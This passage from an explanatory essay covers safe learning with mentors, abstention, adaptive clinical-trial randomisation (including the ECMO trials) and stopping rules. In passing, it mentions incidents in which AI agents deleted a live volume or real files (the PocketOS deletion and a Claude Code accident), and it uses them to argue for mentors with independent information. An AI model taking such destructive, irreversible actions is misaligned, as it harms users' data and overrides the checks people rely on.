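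The agent must therefore also know that the mentor's policy belongs to some class of rules simple enough to learn from examples. "Brake if the obstacle is closer than some distance" is such a rule because only the distance is unknown, and each answer from the mentor narrows it down for every state at once. The proofs measure this simplicity using two standard quantities from learning theory, the VC dimension and the Littlestone dimension. The proofs that use the VC dimension also require that the environment not concentrate on a few states chosen to fool the agent.

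### From few mistakes to little lost reward

Plaut and colleagues prove their result by reducing the problem, in three stages, to one that theorists had already solved. They start with a predictor that hears the mentor's answer after every step. For a simple enough class of rules, such a predictor makes very few mistakes, a number that grows at most with the logarithm of the number of steps, T. The stages are:

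1. If the predictor hears answers on only k of the T steps, chosen at random, its mistakes rise to about T/k.
2. The agent follows a mistaken prediction only when the mentor took the same action within a distance ε. By local generalisation, each mistake then adds at most Lε to the chance of catastrophe, so all of them add at most about Lε × T/k.
3. A catastrophe can cost the agent at most all its reward, which is 1 per step for T steps. Its regret is therefore at most about T times the added chance of catastrophe.

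The last stage has to rule out an agent that avoids disaster but achieves nothing. It can do so because the agent never sees rewards or risks, and so behaves the same way whatever counts as a catastrophe. The bound on the added chance of catastrophe therefore holds for every definition that satisfies local generalisation, including "reaching a state that the mentor would have avoided". An agent that does well under all these definitions must end up in roughly the same states as the mentor and act about as well there.

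Regret here compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and makes a separate run. If the mentor goes to heaven and the agent goes to hell, the agent's regret is T − 1, even if it does the best it can in hell.

### What the guarantee means over a million steps

The theorem sets the distance threshold at ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and the number of random requests at k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Take a million steps, with one number describing each state and L equal to 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, ε is 0.001 and k is about 32,000. The predictor makes about 32 mistakes, each adding at most 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, or about 3% in total. Multiplying by a million steps gives a regret of about 32,000, the same order as the number of requests:

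n = 1: 1,000,000^(3/4) ≈ 32,000

n = 10: 1,000,000^(21/22) ≈ 530,000

Both quantities grow more slowly than time, so the share of steps on which the agent asks and its average loss per step both shrink. With n = 1, the agent asks on 10% of steps over ten thousand steps, 3% over a million and 1% over a hundred million. With n = 10, it asks on 53% over a million steps and 39% over a billion, and the share reaches 10% only after 10²² steps. The full regret bound also includes the logarithm of T, which is about 14 for a million steps. With n = 10, that pushes the bound above a million, the most any agent could lose in that many steps, so the bound guarantees nothing.

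Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm is valuable as a proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an environment with traps without trying everything.

For n = 1, a designer who finds a 3% added risk too high can reduce it to about 1 in 10,000 with a threshold of 0.00001 and 100,000 random requests. The smaller threshold can require another 100,000 requests, so the agent would ask on about a fifth of its steps. With n = 10, practically every state would look unfamiliar at that threshold, and the agent would ask at almost every step.

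### What other methods require of the mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell studied only how to avoid catastrophe and left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward with few requests. For n = 1 and a million steps, their bounds come to about 100,000 requests and 1% added risk, so the later algorithm makes fewer requests but adds more risk.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) obtains a stronger result for a simpler kind of environment. The agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds, each with finitely many states and a description of how the advisor behaves in it. It picks one of these worlds at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for that world for a while. It takes an action only if the advisor might take that action in every world the agent still considers possible. Otherwise, it lets the advisor act.

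This check is reliable because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap. The advisor must also have some minimum chance of taking the best action in each state, so the best actions eventually pass the check. The agent can therefore approach the best possible policy even if the advisor picks at random among the safe actions. With an effective horizon of a million steps, the agent delegates on the order of 32 times, ignoring constants. But those constants grow quickly with the number of possible worlds, and for 100 worlds one factor alone is 1,000.

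In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) allow infinitely many possible worlds and assume neither resets nor a finite set of states. Their agent takes its most probable models of the world until they account for a chosen share, β, of its belief, then picks the policy with the best worst-case result among those models. It is more likely to ask the mentor when the mentor seems able to get much more reward than that result, and it always asks if every policy's worst case has a value of zero.

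The main safety result covers any event that has never happened before, provided that a computer can recognise it within set limits on time and memory. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause the event. The proof resembles the "Try Everything" argument with the reward reversed. For any such event, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever after. Nothing the agent has seen can count against this model. If β is high enough to include it, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent does something else or asks the supervisor.

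The designers don't have to define the catastrophe or even think of it, but the agent must be extremely pessimistic for this protection to work. If the model in which the event is fatal starts with a probability of one in a million, keeping the chance of failure below 1% requires a pessimism level β of 99.999999%. The agent can be less pessimistic if it first watches the mentor for a while, because this concentrates its beliefs on accurate models. But the calculation is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the result doesn't limit how long the agent may take to match its mentor.

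Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent named Mentee, which is more likely to ask for help when it expects to learn a lot from watching the mentor. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so it eventually has little left to learn, and its requests become rare. They tested it on a 10 × 10 grid with hidden traps, using a mentor that avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. In 20 simulations, Mentee asked on about 6.7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and three agents that explored on their own. But only its exploration is safe. When it isn't asking, it does whatever it expects to earn the most reward, and it can enter a trap if that expectation is wrong.

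Requests become rare under all five methods, but the methods differ in what they need from the mentor:

| Method | What the mentor must do | What the agent achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut, Zhu and Russell | Follow a fixed policy that the agent can learn | Avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor |
| Plaut and colleagues | Follow a fixed policy that the agent can learn | Earns nearly as much as the mentor |
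| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | Earns nearly as much as the best policy |
| Cohen and Hutter | Follow any policy that the agent considers possible | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor, and probably never causes a new kind of event first |
| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Follow any policy that the agent considers possible | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor |

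### Declining when there is nobody to ask

*Learning When Not to Learn* replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. In each round the agent sees an input, again a list of n numbers, and either abstains or commits. Abstaining scores 0. Committing runs a policy the agent already has, whose score is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent sees a noisy version of the score when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

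In the model, an input's unfamiliarity is its distance from a central point, where committing is known to be beneficial. The model also assumes the score changes by at most L per unit of distance. If L is 1, committing at a distance of 5 can lose at most 5.

For a run of T rounds, the agent always abstains beyond a distance of ln T, which is about 14 for a million rounds. It divides the region inside that distance into small cubes. In each cube it keeps committing until its results show with enough confidence that committing there does harm, and from then on it abstains there. The agent does make harmful mistakes, but with L equal to 1 none loses much more than 14. If the inputs come independently from a fixed distribution, its regret is at most of this order:

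T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × (chance that an input is farther away than ln T)

The first term covers mistakes made while learning, and the second covers the gains missed by abstaining on distant inputs. Both grow more slowly than T, but they can still be too large for the guarantee to be useful. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the first term alone is about 1.9 million, ignoring constants, while an agent that never committed would lose at most 1 million. The guarantee becomes better than never committing only after about 25 million rounds.

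The paper also proves two negative results. One concerns algorithms that always commit in the first round, regardless of the input, as many bandit algorithms do when they try every arm once. Suppose the score is 1 − L × distance, and the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average distance and the expected loss from that first commitment are both infinite. Abstaining for a fixed number of rounds first would not help.

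The other result shows that caution can also fail. Suppose a run lasts 1,000 rounds, every input is at a distance of 1,000, and L is 1. In one world, committing always scores 1. In another, the score falls steadily with distance, so committing once scores −999. The agent cannot tell at the start which world it is in, and it cannot find out by abstaining. If it never commits, it loses 1,000 in the good world, and if it commits even once, it loses at least 999 in the bad one. If the two worlds are equally likely, every strategy loses at least about 500 on average, and this minimum grows in proportion to the length of the run.

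The agent cannot learn safely here because it can infer almost nothing about such distant inputs from what it knows about the central point. At a distance of 1,000, the assumptions allow any score from about −1,000 to 1. The agent could extend its knowledge gradually if there were inputs at intermediate distances, but there are none. It therefore faces the same problem as in Heaven or Hell, even though it can decline.

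The model only partly captures irreversible harm. The paper acknowledges that a loss of 1,000 ruins a run of 1,000 rounds but hardly matters in a run of a billion, whereas no amount of later success gets an agent out of a trap. The model also requires abstaining to be safe, and a surgical robot halfway through an operation cannot safely stop.

### Trainees and standard care

A trainee surgeon learns much as an agent with a mentor does. The trainee watches, then operates under supervision, and calls a senior colleague when something looks unfamiliar. But the senior colleague can also explain, while the mentors in these proofs only demonstrate one action at a time. An explanation such as "Don't cut there, because a nerve runs behind it" covers many situations that the trainee has never seen.

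Cohen and colleagues think it is better for a machine's mentor to step in without being asked, as a senior surgeon can, if the mentor can recognise danger when it arises. But a dangerous sequence of actions may be too complicated to occur to a mentor, who would then never take it but may also fail to see the danger when an agent begins it. Asking mentors what they would do can therefore be safer than asking them to approve a plan. Before the PocketOS deletion, an engineer might well have approved "deleting a staging volume", but if asked what to do about a credential mismatch, the same engineer would probably have corrected the credentials.

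In a drug trial, standard care often serves as the fallback. A doctor who is worried about a patient on the new drug can usually switch the patient back to the ordinary treatment, whose results are well known. *Learning When Not to Learn* cites several algorithms that rely on a fallback like this. They generally assume that a single step can do only limited damage, and that the fallback exceeds the safety requirement by a known margin, which leaves room for exploration. Suppose standard care cures 80% of patients and the requirement is to cure 75% overall. Even if the new drug cures nobody, an agent could give it to 6.25% of patients and still meet the requirement:

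0.9375 × 80% = 75%

This limit is reasonable when an agent is choosing between advertisements. It doesn't work for traps, and it is too permissive for patients, because an average of 75% can be met even if some patients who would have recovered on standard care don't recover.

### Mentors who do not know

Most of these guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't protect an agent whose mentor is bad. Suppose a mentor makes one fatal mistake in every 200,000 steps on average. The mentor has less than a 1% chance of surviving a million steps. An agent that does exactly as well has no regret, but it will almost certainly make a fatal mistake over the same period. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

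Kosoy's agent can outperform a mediocre advisor, but only if that advisor never enters a trap. If the advisor sometimes enters one, the agent may conclude that the fatal action is safe. The pessimistic agent has a similar weakness, because its protection covers only events that have never happened. Once a mentor has switched off an alarm, even for a good reason, the theorem no longer covers cases where the agent switches it off.

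Weak experts can still be very useful. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compared five ways of learning with help from an imperfect automatic controller. The controller was poor at flying a simulated aircraft in a circle, but four of the five methods scored more than 9,000 out of a possible 10,000 on that task, while an agent that learned without the controller scored −6,099. In a task with water tanks, the controller was nearly as good as a trained agent, and four of the five methods did slightly worse than learning alone. The method that scored highest on the aircraft task relied on the controller early in training and then dropped it, and it was the most fragile when the controller was badly tuned. A crash in these simulations only ended an episode, so the results show how well poor advice can help an agent learn, but not whether it prevents permanent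 harm.

### Too many requests

An agent that makes one decision per second takes about twelve days to make a million. If it made 32,000 requests in that time, the mentor would have to answer one about every 30 seconds, day and night, and if it made 530,000, about one every two seconds. The proofs assume that the mentor's policy stays the same no matter how often the agent asks, but people get tired, and someone who has approved 500 harmless requests may approve the next one without reading it. *Learning When Not to Learn* adds that giving every agent a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of agents grows.

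The agent also has to wait for the supervisor's answer. If a backup driver takes two seconds to react, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 60 metres in that time. Asking for help is useful only if the agent can do something safe while it waits, such as slowing down, or if it recognises the unfamiliar situation early enough for the supervisor to respond.

Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded examples could greatly reduce the number of requests, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of state. *Ask to Learn* (2026) starts from such a dataset and works out how to divide questions among states so that the agent reaches a target accuracy with as few questions as possible. Some uncertainty may remain however many questions the agent asks, because the answers don't cover every action. Copies of an agent could also share the answers they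 receive, so a mentor would have to handle each new situation only once, but a wrong answer would then reach every copy.

### Situations that only look familiar

An agent that asks for help in unfamiliar situations has to recognise them. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly. They note that the practical equivalent is reliably detecting inputs unlike any seen before, which is still a major open problem.

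The danger is greatest when the agent's description of a state leaves out something important. Suppose an agent has seen an engineer delete a test volume, and the list of numbers it uses to describe a state doesn't include whether a volume is live. A live volume that otherwise matches the test volume is at zero distance from it, so the agent will treat deleting it as familiar, however small its threshold is. Local generalisation fails here too, because no value of L allows two states at zero distance to have different risks.

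Adding the missing information solves that problem, but each added number enlarges the space of possible states. Going from 10 numbers to 20 raises requests to the mentor over a million steps from about 530,000 to 720,000. Leaving out details reduces the mentor's work, but the designer may leave out one that matters.

Cohen and Hutter point out that if the environment changes, an action the agent once saw a mentor take in some state may no longer be safe there. For example, an agent that learned to run a clean-up command last year may not notice that the command now affects different files.

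Asking may not help if the mentor sees only what the agent sees. In the September accident with Claude Code, a directory junction made real files appear inside a test copy. Someone who looked only at the folder's contents could have made the same mistake. The mentor needs a separate source of information, such as the hosting provider's record of which volumes are live.

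## Dividing trials between options as results come in

Sometimes nobody, including the mentor, knows which option is better. Someone then has to try both, and each new patient or user can get only one. Assigning people equally makes the comparison simple, but half of them get the worse option even after the results have begun to show which one it is. Response-adaptive randomisation instead changes the chance of being assigned to each option as results come in. Statisticians have argued about it since the 1930s, and learning agents now use the same methods in online services.

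### Rules for choosing the next arm

Under fixed equal allocation, every patient has an equal chance of entering each arm throughout the trial. Researchers often randomise in small blocks to keep the arms the same size.

Play-the-winner chooses each patient's arm based only on the latest result. It repeats the same arm after a success and switches to the other after a failure. If arm A succeeds 60% of the time and arm B 50%, runs on A last 2.5 patients on average and runs on B last 2. B therefore gets 2 ÷ 4.5, or 44%, of the patients, however long the trial continues. A doctor who knows the last result also knows the next assignment, and could hold back a sicker patient. A randomised version avoids this by drawing a ball from an urn to choose each patient's arm. The urn starts with one ball for each arm. A success adds a ball for the arm just used, and a failure adds one for the other arm.

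Thompson sampling uses all the results so far to calculate the probability that each arm is the best, then assigns the next patient with those probabilities. Suppose A has succeeded in three of four patients and B in one of four. If every success rate was equally plausible at the start, the probability that A is better is 90%, so the next patient has a 90% chance of getting A. That is a large shift after eight patients, since two drugs that each work half the time would give A a lead at least this big about 14% of the time. A common way to make the shift smaller is to take the square root of each probability and rescale the results to add up to 100%, which gives the next patient a 75% chance of getting A.

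The Gittins index also counts the value of what a trial will reveal. An arm's index is the guaranteed reward per step that would be just as attractive as trying the arm with the option to give it up later. Suppose an untried drug either always works or never does, with equal probability, and each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the index is g, then:

10g = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9g, so g ≈ 0.91

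The left side is the value of taking g forever. The right side is the value of trying the drug, which either works forever or fails once, after which the agent takes g from the next step on. The agent would therefore try this drug before one known to work 90% of the time. If each step counted for 0.99 times the one before, the index would be 0.99. An agent that cares more about the future is more willing to give the present patient a treatment with a 50% chance of working instead of one that is nearly certain to work.

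### The ECMO trials

Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) adds oxygen to a newborn's blood in a machine outside the body while the lungs recover. In 1985, Robert Bartlett's team at the University of Michigan compared it with conventional care, using the urn to assign treatments. The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional care and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived, which left 11 survivors on ECMO and one death on conventional care.

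One way to judge this result is a re-randomisation test. It keeps every baby's outcome fixed, as if the treatment made no difference, and works out how often the urn would have produced this split:

1/2 × 1/3 × (3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13) = 1/26, or about 4%

A test that ignores the urn and assumes each of the 12 babies was equally likely to be the one who died gives 1 in 12, or about 8%. Neither figure is negligible, and the comparison depends on one baby, who may have been unusually ill. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that the controversy kept the method out of most trials for the next 20 years.

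Pearl O'Rourke's team at Boston Children's Hospital published a larger, two-stage trial in 1989. The team first randomised babies equally between ECMO and conventional care until four had died on one treatment. By then, four of the ten babies on conventional care had died, and none of the nine on ECMO. If four of the 19 had been bound to die whatever their treatment, there was a 5% chance that all four would be on conventional care. In the second stage, every baby got ECMO, and 19 of 20 survived. *Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) in pediatric congenital heart disease* gives the final totals as 28 survivors out of 29 on ECMO and six out of ten on conventional care. These totals look more decisive than the first stage alone, but the last 20 babies had no comparison group treated at the same time.

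*Pediatric ECMO Research* notes that the consent process in both trials was also controversial. Doctors asked for consent only from the parents of babies assigned to ECMO. The other parents did not know their child was in a trial.

The British trial, published in *The Lancet* in 1996, kept allocation equal throughout, randomising 185 babies to conventional care or referral to an ECMO centre. Of the 92 on conventional care, 54 died, compared with 30 of the 93 referred for ECMO. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in a thousand trials. A later review of four trials, covering 244 babies, found that 77% survived with ECMO and 44% without it.

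If the British babies on conventional care had died at the same rate as those on ECMO, about 24 more would have lived. Many of them would have had conventional care anyway, because few British centres offered ECMO. But the 1985 trial had already correctly favoured ECMO after giving only one baby conventional care. Its evidence convinced so few people that the next two trials gave conventional care to another 102 babies. Starting the urn with more balls, or allocating babies equally in a first stage, would have given later babies some protection and produced a more convincing comparison.

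### How much the participants gain

Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of two treatments with success rates of 25% and 35%. A trial that splits patients equally needs about 654 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, so the trials with 200 patients were too small to be reliable. A trial went the "wrong way" if the worse treatment got more patients than the better one by over 10% of the trial's size.

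| Rule | Successes in 200 patients | Wrong way | Successes in 654 patients | Wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blocks | 60 | 0% | 196 | 0% |
| Urn | 61 | 1% | 199 | 0% |
| Targeted ratio | 61 | 0.3% | 199 | 0% |
| Thompson sampling, tempered most at the start | 63 | 4% | 210 | 1% |
| Thompson sampling | 65 | 14% | 220 | 4% |
| Randomised Gittins rule, blocks of ten | 66 | 10% | 222 | 5% |
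| Everyone on the better arm | 70 | 0% | 229 | 0% |

The rules that help participants most are also the most likely to give far more patients the worse treatment. In the worst 2.5% of the larger trials, the Gittins rule gave the worse treatment to at least 635 of the 654 patients. The targeted ratio, which aims for the split that minimises failures at a given statistical power, avoids this but adds only three successes in 654 patients. The risk shrinks when one treatment is much better. When one treatment had a success rate of 25% and the other more than about 40%, assigning each patient by coin toss was more likely to produce an imbalance towards the worse treatment than any of the adaptive rules.

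Critics also argue that adaptive trials need more patients. Sim (2019), in *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, points out that a smaller share of a larger trial can still be more people on the worse arm. The trial would have to be much larger for this to happen. The most tempered version of Thompson sampling gave the worse arm to about 191 of the 654 patients, or 29%, compared with 327 under equal allocation. At that share, a trial would need more than about 1,120 patients to put more people on the worse arm than equal allocation did with 654.

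London, who defends adaptive allocation on ethical grounds, accepts that it is usually less efficient than equal allocation with two arms. Adaptive allocation looks better with several arms, a shared control group and quick results. Robertson and colleagues reply that power depends on the allocation rule, and that equal allocation is not always the most powerful choice. With success rates of 90% and 70%, the most informative split puts about 60% of patients in the worse arm, because its results vary more. *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) reported a design with some of Thompson sampling's benefit to patients and about the same power as equal allocation in a trial of 250 patients.

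A loss of power matters more when more people will rely on the answer. Thompson sampling gained about five successes among the 200 patients. Suppose it also made the trial one percentage point less likely to identify the better drug. Each future patient given the worse drug has a 10-point lower chance of success, so the expected loss is 0.001 successes per future patient. At 5,000 future patients, the loss equals the gain. Adapting would be worthwhile for a rare childhood cancer, which has fewer future patients than that, but for heart disease, which has far more, it would lose more successes than it gained. A designer could do the same calculation for an agent, whose findings may guide millions of later decisions or only the next few hundred.

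### Drift, delay and missing results

An adaptive trial can also show a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two drugs are equally good, but healthier patients join as the trial goes on. The first 100 patients are split evenly, and about 40% recover on each drug. A is slightly ahead by chance, so it gets 80 of the next 100 patients, of whom about 60% recover on each drug. Over the whole trial, about 52% of patients recover on A and 46% on B, because a larger share of A's patients joined late.

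A: (50 × 0.4 + 80 × 0.6) ÷ 130 = 52%

B: (50 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.6) ÷ 70 = 46%

Drug A now looks better only because more of its patients joined late. Robertson and colleagues describe simulations in which success rates rose by 24 percentage points over a trial of 100 patients. The Gittins rule's false positive rate rose from 5% to nearly 25%, while the targeted ratio's stayed close to 5%. Comparing the drugs within each period removes A's false advantage, but it can require more patients. Re-randomisation tests also protect against drift, usually with some loss of power. Drift has to be large to do serious damage, but it is probably more common for learning agents than for trials, because an agent that sends people messages can change how they respond to the next one.

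Allocation also depends on results arriving in time. If a drug's benefit shows within days and its harm after months, the rule will assign more patients to the drug before anyone sees the harm. Researchers can use an early sign in place of the final outcome, but this doesn't help if the early sign is good and the drug later causes liver failure.

Missing results can be worse than late ones. Robertson and colleagues cite simulations in which adaptive rules assigned more patients to the arm with missing data. Filling each gap with the average result largely solved the problem, but in these simulations results went missing regardless of how patients had fared. If a harmful setting in an app drives people to delete the app, the missing results are the bad ones, and filling them in with the average of those who stayed would hide the harm.

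### Early patients and late ones

The first patients in an adaptive trial benefit little from the adapting, because there are hardly any results to adapt to. Later patients have a better chance of getting the better treatment, partly because of what happened to the earlier ones. Sim doubts that this is fair. Patients who understand the design might prefer to wait, but they cannot all join last, and the sickest may not be able to wait. Christopher Palmer, a defender of adaptive designs, answers that medical progress means treating tomorrow's patients better than today's. Sim replies that investigators are responsible for a difference their own design creates.

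Equal allocation spreads the burden across all participants rather than removing it, so late patients still face a 50% chance of getting the arm that looks worse. Adaptive allocation is hard to reject on fairness alone if it helps later patients and leaves early ones no worse off than equal allocation would. The case for it is weaker if the trial has to recruit more people, or if unlucky early results send later patients to the worse arm.

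Sim also raises a harder objection to answer, which is why anyone still gets an arm when the evidence is strong enough to move patients away from it for their own good. The statistician Richard Royall argued that a doctor who follows the evidence for the patient's sake should give the next patient the better treatment with certainty. Keeping a small chance of the worse treatment serves the research, so benefit to patients is at most half of the reason for the design.

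Changing the odds during a trial also makes consent harder. Someone who joins at even odds may want to know when the odds reach nine to one, and whether they are on the treatment that is doing worse. Telling them could lead people on that treatment to drop out, which would spoil the comparison. Patients told that "the odds follow the results" may also think the trial picks a treatment to suit them personally, when it still assigns treatments at random and only changes the odds.

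### What regulators accept

Regulators allow response-adaptive randomisation but ask for a good reason to use it. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which coordinates drug regulators' rules, endorsed the draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* for consultation in June 2025. Under the draft, sponsors should fix the allocation procedure in advance, explain how they will deal with drift, and control false positives. It mentions changing the allocation odds at only one or a few planned points as one method. It discourages deterministic rules such as play-the-winner, because staff can predict the next assignment.

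According to the draft, an algorithm that assigns patients based on efficacy may also leave too few of them on a treatment that is slightly less effective but safer overall. The trial would then have too little evidence to show that this treatment was the better choice, a problem that matters for rare harms.

The E20 guideline is not yet binding. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), the notice that released the draft in the United States, marks it as not for implementation. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, February 2026) reported that drug companies objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones. ICH did not finalise E20 at its June 2026 meeting. The final guideline listed in Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* is on good clinical practice, and ICH scheduled its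 next assembly for 17 and 18 November. Existing regional guidance remains in force until ICH adopts a final text.

*Towards Regulatory-Confirmed Adaptive Clinical Trials* proposes a design that would keep the regulators' test simple. Researchers randomise patients equally between arms up to a certain point and use only those patients to test whether the drug works. An algorithm then chooses whom to recruit next and which arm to give them, concentrating on the kinds of patients for whom the drug's effect is most uncertain. The algorithm cannot affect the main test, but that test has fewer patients and so less power. The second stage aims to learn who benefits from the drug, not to spare participants the worse arm, so they may still be taking a risk mainly for others.

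### Communities of experts, or one learner

Some critics say that adaptive randomisation becomes unethical once the odds change. They argue that the trial starts in equipoise, but a shift to 70:30 shows that it now favours one treatment, yet it still gives the other to 30% of patients. London replies that this argument treats the trial as one mind with one set of beliefs.

Under London's test for clinical equipoise, a lottery between A and B is acceptable, whatever the odds, as long as some competent doctors would choose A for that patient and others would choose B. As results favouring A come in, some of B's supporters change their minds, while others want more evidence. London interprets the lottery's odds as a model of this process. A 30% chance of being assigned B represents the chance that, in an idealised health system, a patient sent to a random doctor would meet one who still recommends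 B. Bothwell and Kesselheim (2017), in *The Real‐World Ethics of Adaptive‐Design Clinical Trials*, also argue that clinical equipoise is the right standard for these trials.

Sim finds London's argument for unequal odds persuasive but doubts that it gives a reason to keep changing them. London argues that participants get a better chance of receiving the treatment that turns out to be best. If researchers stopped the trial at the first sign of a difference, doctors who still favored treatment B would go on prescribing it outside the trial, and nobody would learn anything from it.

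The model fits even ordinary trials only loosely, because the weights usually come from a formula, not a survey of doctors. In the earlier example, Thompson sampling moved to 90:10 after eight patients. Few doctors would change their practice on so little evidence, so those odds don't describe any real or ideal profession. A designer who relies on London's defence should choose a rule that shifts the odds about as fast as informed experts would change their minds.

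When a single learning agent allocates the treatments, the weights are that agent's beliefs, or the closest thing a machine has to beliefs. London's argument for allowing the lottery still applies, because it depends on whether experts support each option, not on who sets the odds. If competent doctors would prescribe either drug for a patient, a hospital may let an agent choose between them at 50:50 or 90:10. But the agent's weights no longer show whether any expert still supports an option. Suppose the last expert has abandoned drug B, and the agent still picks it with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Over 10,000 decisions, about ten people will get a treatment that every expert has rejected. Someone other than the agent has to notice this and remove B.

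An agent may also act much faster than experts can change their minds. If it makes 10,000 decisions overnight, doctors have no time to revise their views between decisions, so every decision relies on the previous day's disagreement among them. Working in batches would help, with people reviewing each batch before the next begins, as in the cycle of deployments that Gazi and colleagues describe. If the agent can invent new actions, London's defence doesn't cover them until some expert would recommend them.

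London also values slow and varied changes of mind because they help keep a profession from settling too early on a wrong answer. A single learner with one set of starting beliefs lacks this protection, so a run of unlucky results shifts its whole judgment at once. A minimum share of trials for each arm would continue to produce evidence about every arm, but it would also continue to expose people to the worse one, so it is suitable only for arms that experts still consider acceptable.

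### Why a good algorithm returns to the worse arm

Even an excellent bandit algorithm never entirely stops trying the arm that looks worse. Suppose A succeeds 60% of the time and B 50%, and the agent doesn't know these rates. After n trials of B with about half of them successful, B is probably worse. But its true rate could be slightly above 60%, with an unlucky run so far. The chance of a run that misleading shrinks roughly as e^(−0.0204n). The number 0.0204 measures how hard it is to mistake one rate for the other:

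0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.0204

After 100 trials of B, the chance is still about 13%. If the agent abandoned B at that point and was wrong, it would lose a little on every later step. Over T steps, the chance of error has to fall to about 1/T to keep that expected loss small, so the agent needs about this many trials of B:

ln(T) ÷ 0.0204 = 9.21 ÷ 0.0204 ≈ 450, for T = 10,000

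Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved in 1985 that no algorithm that performs well whatever the true success rates are can beat this rate in the long run. Robertson and colleagues note that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in this sense. For comparison, equal allocation would use B 5,000 times in 10,000 steps, and play-the-winner about 4,400 times.

The bound is asymptotic, so it describes how the number of trials grows as T becomes very large. It doesn't guarantee at least 450 trials of B in any particular run of 10,000 steps. For T = 100, the formula gives 226 trials of B, more than the total number of steps. The figure of 450 is therefore best read as a rough estimate.

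Suppose each use of B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing permanent harm. Then 450 uses cause 0.45 expected harms, with about a 36% chance of at least one. Equal allocation would cause five expected harms, so the algorithm cuts the expected harm by 91%. That is a large improvement if the harms fall on separate patients and everyone accepts some risk, but a 36% chance is far too high if a single harm would end everything. The expected number of harms also grows without limit as the algorithm runs longer, although slowly. Over 100 million steps, the formula gives about 900 trials of B.

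Like a Bayesian agent that gives up exploring, the Gittins rule is exempt from the bound because it may permanently abandon an arm after a few bad results, sometimes wrongly.

The calculation also assumes that the dangerous arm has the lower success rate. If A carries the 1 in 1,000 risk instead, the same algorithm uses it about 9,550 times and is expected to cause about 9.5 harms, nearly twice as many as equal allocation would. Unless the results the agent learns from include these harms, it will keep choosing A however many people A injures.

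## Deciding when to stop

An algorithm that keeps choosing a harmful arm will continue until something outside it stops it. Clinical trials use a stopping rule, which is a condition set in advance for halting the experiment. Such a rule is hard to write because checking the results often enough will eventually produce a false alarm.

### Why repeated looks mislead

A difference is significant at the 5% level if luck alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time. Suppose two drugs are equally good, and researchers test the difference after each fifth of the patients, planning to stop at the first significant result. Their chance of a false alarm is about 14%, rather than the 23% (1 − 0.95⁵) it would be if the five tests used separate patients, because the tests share many of the same patients. The chance rises to 19% with ten tests and 32% with fifty. A researcher who never stopped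 testing would be certain to get a false alarm eventually, because the measured difference fluctuates by luck and each test is another chance for it to be significant.

Checking results repeatedly also raises the false alarm rate in online tests that compare two versions of a product. In simulations, *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* found false alarm rates above 8% with two checks and above 11% with four when the analysis wasn't adjusted for repeated checking. A learning agent that checks after every action makes thousands of checks.

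### Three boundaries over five looks

The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence at each check of the data, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole trial stays near 5%. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares the three best-known ways to do this. The table shows how small the p-value (the probability that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed) must be to stop the trial.

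| Look | Share of data | Haybittle–Peto | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Haybittle–Peto is the simplest rule. Its four early looks at the data add at most 0.4 percentage points to the false alarm rate, so researchers can leave the final test almost unchanged. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting trials, quotes one trial that used this rule for roughly yearly looks and did not adjust the final test.

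Of the other two rules, Pocock's stops the trial when the standardised difference passes a fixed value, so every analysis uses the same p-value threshold, as *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* explains. O'Brien and Fleming's rule applies a fixed value to the accumulated difference instead. Stopping after a fifth of the patients therefore requires about as large an accumulated difference as the final analysis would require from all of them.

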